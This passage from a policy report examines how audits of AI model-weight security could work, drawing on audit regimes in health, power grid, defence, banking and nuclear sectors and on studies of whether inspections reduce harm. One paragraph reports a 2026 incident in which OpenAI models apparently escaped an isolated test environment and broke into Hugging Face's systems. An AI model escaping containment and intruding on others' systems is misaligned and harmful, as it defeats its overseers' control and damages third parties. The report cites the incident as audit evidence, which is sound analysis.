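| US health data | Federal regulator, with contractors | Federal government | Three rounds since 2011 | Documents | No, but it can impose fines | Audit protocol and overall findings |
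| Power grid | Regional organisations under NERC | Electricity users | Every three years for the most important operators | Documents, samples the auditor chooses, site visits | Yes | Common lessons, without names |
| US defence contractors | Mostly the contractor itself, while outside assessments are suspended | Contractor | Every three years, with a yearly declaration | Self-reported scores | Only by withholding contracts | Settlements over false scores |
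| Banks and nuclear plants | Testers hired by banks under supervision; the NRC at plants until 2028 | Banks; plants, through fees | Usually every three years | Attack exercises | Plants must repair; banks must submit a repair plan | Common weaknesses at UK banks; yearly totals for plants |
| EU AI Act | AI Office, sometimes with outside experts | EU | No fixed interval | Written answers so far | In some cases, after a model evaluation | No findings so far |
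| State AI laws | In Illinois, a private firm the developer chooses; no required audit in New York or California | Developer | Yearly from 2028 | Materials from the developer | No | Summary and redacted report |
| Current AI practice | Researchers and firms the company invites | Varies | When the company agrees | Confidential documents, some interviews | No | Some reviews, none of them a test of weight security |

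In most of these cases, the audited organisation supplies the list of things to examine. Grid operators have left generators off their lists, and US defence officials did not always know which contractors held restricted information. AI developers can also lose track of copies of their weights, so the practice of checking the list before the controls carries over directly.

The cases differ most in what happens after a bad result. A grid operator has to fix the problem and prove that it has done so, while a hospital could fail one of the 2016 or 2017 audits and face no follow-up. The cases also differ in who sets the standard. The NRC tells nuclear plants which attackers they must defeat, but developers in Illinois will write their own security frameworks.

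### Whether inspections reduce harm

None of the seven cases includes a good test of whether audits prevent breaches. The best evidence on inspections comes from workplace safety in California, where the state regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 uninspected ones matched by industry, region and number of employees. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injury claims by 26 per cent, and the effect lasted for at least five years, the longest period the study covered.

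In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) explained why the random choice mattered. Inspectors often visit after an accident, and injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so an inspection can look effective when it changed nothing. The researchers also avoided the injury logs that companies keep for the regulator, because inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs, which can make injuries appear to rise. They instead used claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injured employees, which did not have this problem.

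The study found no sign that inspections harmed businesses. About 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 8 per cent.

Levine called the study a randomised controlled trial, but a Department of Labor review rated its evidence as only moderate. The regulator picked the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it picked from and had to choose the comparison firms themselves. Some of those could have been firms that the regulator selected but never inspected. The two groups had similar injury records before the inspections, so a large error seems unlikely.

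Other studies have mostly found similar results. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined results from Europe and North America and found a 25 per cent lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 43 per cent). Inspected workplaces were also less likely to break safety rules, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Earlier reviews summarised in the paper suggest that the threat of sanctions explains much of the effect, and that inspections focused on particular hazards work better than general ones. The finding about sanctions is a reason to doubt that the US health data audits of 2016 and 2017 had much effect, because they had almost no follow-up.

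Unlike a workplace hazard, however, an attacker who finds one route closed looks for another, so fixing one weakness may not protect model weights for as long as a guard on a saw protects workers. The California study is good evidence that inspectors can get organisations to fix known hazards, but its 9.4 per cent fall in injuries is no guide to how far audits would reduce the theft of weights.

There is less research on audits and data breaches. Financial auditors test some of their clients' computer controls, including who can get into which systems. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, first inspected different audit firms in different years. *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2023) found that after an audit firm's first inspection, its clients were 0.4 percentage points less likely to have a breach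 in a given year than the clients of firms not yet inspected. Liu puts this at about a 20 per cent reduction.

The result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser test than the usual 5 per cent. Outside hackers and malware caused only a quarter of the breaches in the data, and the rest included lost laptops and files sent to the wrong person. The journal version, Liu (2025), also reports fewer breaches. Both versions give some support to Brundage and colleagues' proposal for a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB, that would oversee AI auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones.

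However, *The Impact of Security Practices on Regulatory Compliance and Security Performance*, which used survey answers from senior IT managers at 250 health care organisations, found no significant link between how well an organisation complied with regulation and how well its security performed. An audit can also cover the wrong systems. HIPAA Journal describes an audit of the health insurer Premera that ended a few days before hackers got in. The auditors had assessed only the applications that processed claims, which were probably not the hackers' route. Similarly, an AI developer could pass an audit of its customer-facing service while its research cluster remained vulnerable.

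### Foreign states and security clearances

Few of these audits are designed to test whether an organisation could withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence agency, so a developer could pass a similar audit and still have its weights stolen by a state.

States don't always need their best methods. An intelligence agency that can use a contractor's stolen password has no reason to use up a rare software flaw or risk exposing a spy. An audit that finds ordinary weaknesses can force a state to use slower, more expensive or riskier methods. The auditor should say which attackers the company is likely to stop, so that nobody mistakes a good result against criminals for protection against states.

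Even perfect protection of weights would not stop distillation. US agencies say distillation was used to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet.

An auditor testing defences against a particular state needs to know how that state attacks. ProtoThema reported that experts who spoke to the Financial Times called for closer cooperation with the US government, partly because it has classified intelligence on foreign capabilities. Auditors would need security clearances to see that intelligence. Clearances take time, and requiring them for every auditor would shrink an already small field and exclude many foreign specialists. European officials also could not count on access to US secrets.

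Most of the audit team can work without that intelligence. A few cleared specialists could turn it into a list of tests, such as trying to reach the weights through a compromised software update, without revealing which agency uses the method or how anyone found out. The NRC already publishes a general description of the attackers that nuclear plants must defend against and restricts the details. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly suggests giving evaluators different levels of access according to their clearance or the scope of their work. But auditors without clearance cannot judge whether the list is complete.

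### Irreversible theft and missing data

A grid operator can have months to carry out a repair plan. That is too slow for a weakness that exposes model weights, because a later repair cannot recover a stolen copy. Nuclear regulation is a better precedent because it requires a plant to add temporary protection until it can make a lasting repair. A similar rule could require an AI developer to disconnect a server or suspend access within hours.

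The theft of model weights cannot be undone, which also strengthens the case for auditing early, since an investigation after a theft can protect only later models. A stolen model does lose much of its value once better ones are freely available, so auditors should spend the most time on the newest and most dangerous models.

Measuring whether the audits work is harder. Suppose ten developers each face a 5 per cent chance of theft a year, and audits would cut that to 2.5 per cent. Over five years, the expected number of thefts would be 2.5 without audits and 1.25 with them. The chance of no thefts would be about 8 per cent without audits and 28 per cent with them. Five years without a theft would therefore be only modest evidence that audits had helped, and some thefts might go undetected. The California study, by comparison, had more than 800 firms and 11 years of data.

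Regulators can instead measure things that happen more often. They could track how many hidden dummy files a developer's search finds, how long staff take to answer an alert, and how many repairs are finished on time. They can also learn from failures other than theft, such as the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models from what the company called "a highly isolated environment". Hugging Face, whose systems the models broke into, publicly described the attack before OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. Victims can therefore supply evidence that the developer has not published.

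A regulator could also borrow California's random selection. Because there are too few companies to compare, it could randomly choose which of a developer's computing clusters to audit first, then have a second team test all of them. The regulator would need a measure that the audit itself does not distort. If an audit improves logging, recorded incidents may rise even as security gets better, just as injury logs grew fuller after inspectors visited. Counting successful test intrusions would avoid this problem, provided the second team used the same methods on every cluster. Nobody has yet shown that good results on such measures mean fewer thefts.

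### Changing systems and unfinished standards

In EU security exercises for banks, testers attack for at least 12 weeks. In that time an AI developer might release a model, move its research to another cluster and give hundreds of new software agents access to its systems. If the developer were audited every three years, as power grid operators are, the findings would be out of date before the next audit.

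Brundage and colleagues want auditors to return after a major release or a serious incident, in addition to periodic in-depth audits and continuous monitoring. Many controls on weights, including who can approve access and who holds the backup keys, change slowly enough for the periodic audits to cover them. A review after each major change should cover only what has changed. Otherwise developers would have the same reason to put off improvements as US defence contractors, who need a full new assessment after a significant change.

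Automated monitoring adds a security risk, because a permanent connection from the auditor to the developer's network gives attackers another way in. The auditor could instead run the checks on a machine inside the network and let only the results out. The auditor would then have to make sure the developer could not tamper with the machine.

Unfinished standards are a weaker reason to wait. A law could require the measures at RAND's two lowest levels now, since RAND's experts largely agreed on them, and leave the harder measures to a technical body that can update them. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body that would work roughly this way, though the government would have final approval of its standards.

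Developers may treat an early standard as all they need to do, so auditors should be free to report a serious weakness that no rule mentions. In Ontario, a power grid rule on network monitoring will have taken more than five years to reach enforcement, which shows the drawback of putting every technical detail into a slow process.

### A handful of companies

In 2016 and 2017, the US health regulator audited 207 organisations and checked only a few requirements at each. An AI regulator would have so few companies that it could afford a full audit of every one each year. Even if an audit cost $5 million, that would be at most 1 per cent of the revenue of any developer that Illinois requires to have one. A shortage of skilled people is more likely to limit audits than a shortage of money, as it did for a time in defence contracting.

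Because there are so few companies, audit results are harder to publish without identifying a company, and harder to interpret. An auditor who found 12 unregistered copies of model weights at one company would have little basis for calling that number high or low.

It would help to run the same tests at every developer. An auditor could hide the same number of dummy files at each one, or trigger an alert at the same hour on a Sunday, and compare each company's results with its own from the year before. The regulator could see all the results and publish only the trend.

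Developers might also benefit from sharing an auditor. Liu found that after one client of an audit firm had a breach, the firm's other clients became less likely to have one, perhaps because the auditors had learned what to look for. The finding is tentative because it was not statistically significant in some stricter comparisons. A shared auditor would also hold details of several developers' defences, which would make it a more attractive target to attackers.

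### Openly released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, so controls against their theft no longer serve a purpose and there is no reason to audit those controls.

The controls still matter before publication. A thief who takes the weights early could use the model before the developer has finished testing it or has decided that it is too dangerous to release. The developer may also keep versions that it never intends to publish, such as one without safeguards. The auditor should apply the same tests to all these unpublished weights as it would at a closed company.

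After release, the auditor can check that users are downloading the file the developer tested. An intruder who replaced that file could plant hidden behaviour in every copy downloaded afterwards. Comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published would reveal the change, unless the intruder had altered the published fingerprint too.

### Auditors as a security risk

An auditor's files would help a thief, and giving outsiders access has led to a leak before. Hurel and colleagues recount that in 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

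Large audit firms have had breaches of their own. Alhusaini, Lamoreaux and Newton (2022), in *Auditor reputation, client IPOs, and audit firm data breaches*, studied 868 companies that went public with one of the four largest firms as their auditor. If the auditor had disclosed a breach in the previous 90 days, the company's final share price was about 4.1 per cent lower than otherwise expected. The draft study measures damage to reputation from breaches that did not expose information about the share sales. An auditor's breach that exposed an AI developer's security weaknesses could do much more harm.

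Hurel and colleagues give the most detailed account of these risks for AI. They consulted 39 experts, mainly in three workshops, and identified seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the work has ended. They also rated how much each type of access contributes to each risk. The ratings are expert judgements, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, a frontier developer, supported the project. The paper covers private evaluators rather than government regulators, but both would create many of the same technical risks.

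Hurel and colleagues' risk ratings suggest that auditing weight security requires different precautions from testing a model's behaviour. They rate permission to read the model's internals, including its weights, as high risk for theft and accidental exposure. A security auditor can usually avoid needing that permission by testing with dummy files, but may need access to servers and networks. Hurel and colleagues rate that access as medium risk for theft and high risk for stolen credentials and lingering access, and describe it as the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

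Attackers can use credentials issued to an outsider to break into a company's systems. In an attack reported in August 2025, they stole login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and used them to copy large volumes of data. To reduce this risk at an AI developer, Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, only the permissions the work requires, and credentials that expire automatically. They also recommend assessing the evaluator's own security before granting access and checking for dormant accounts afterwards.

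### Reading rooms, split access and restricted reports

A reading room lets auditors study sensitive files on the developer's premises, using computers that cannot send data out, so they don't take away a copy that could be stolen. Brundage and colleagues support this kind of on-site access, and Hurel and colleagues recommend "no-export environments", which apply the same idea to computer systems.

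The developer could keep the first auditor's notes and samples in a sealed file on site and give the regulator only the file's digital fingerprint. The regulator could then send a second auditor to repeat the work and confirm from the fingerprint that nobody had changed the file.

Splitting access among the team limits what any one person can leak. One specialist might examine the network while another examines the encryption keys. But some weaknesses are serious only in combination, like Larkfield's faulty limit on outbound traffic and its unanswered weekend alert. So at least one senior auditor has to see all the findings, preferably in the reading room.

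Hurel and colleagues also recommend recording evaluators' sessions, which would help catch an auditor who misuses access. In a security audit, however, the developer could use the recordings to see which records the auditor is about to sample. Staff who are not under audit could hold the recordings until the test ends or an alarm suggests that the auditor's account has been stolen.

The written report needs protection too. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators, and giving the public a summary or a redacted copy. They also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly. An auditor who relied on such summaries would need to check some of them against the originals, because a summary could leave out an important failure.

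Officials could read the full findings in the reading room instead of relying on a redacted version, and take away only a list of repairs and deadlines. The public could learn more once the repairs are finished, though a long delay makes the lessons less useful. The US health regulator released the findings of its 2016 and 2017 audits in 2020, according to Foley's *OCR Says HIPAA Audits Will Resume* (2024).

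Private auditors can promise in a contract to keep secrets, report any breach of their own systems and destroy the developer's data after the audit. Government inspectors would need equivalent duties in law. In either case, someone should check that the auditor has closed its accounts and deleted its files, and should require the same kind of evidence that the auditor demanded from the developer.
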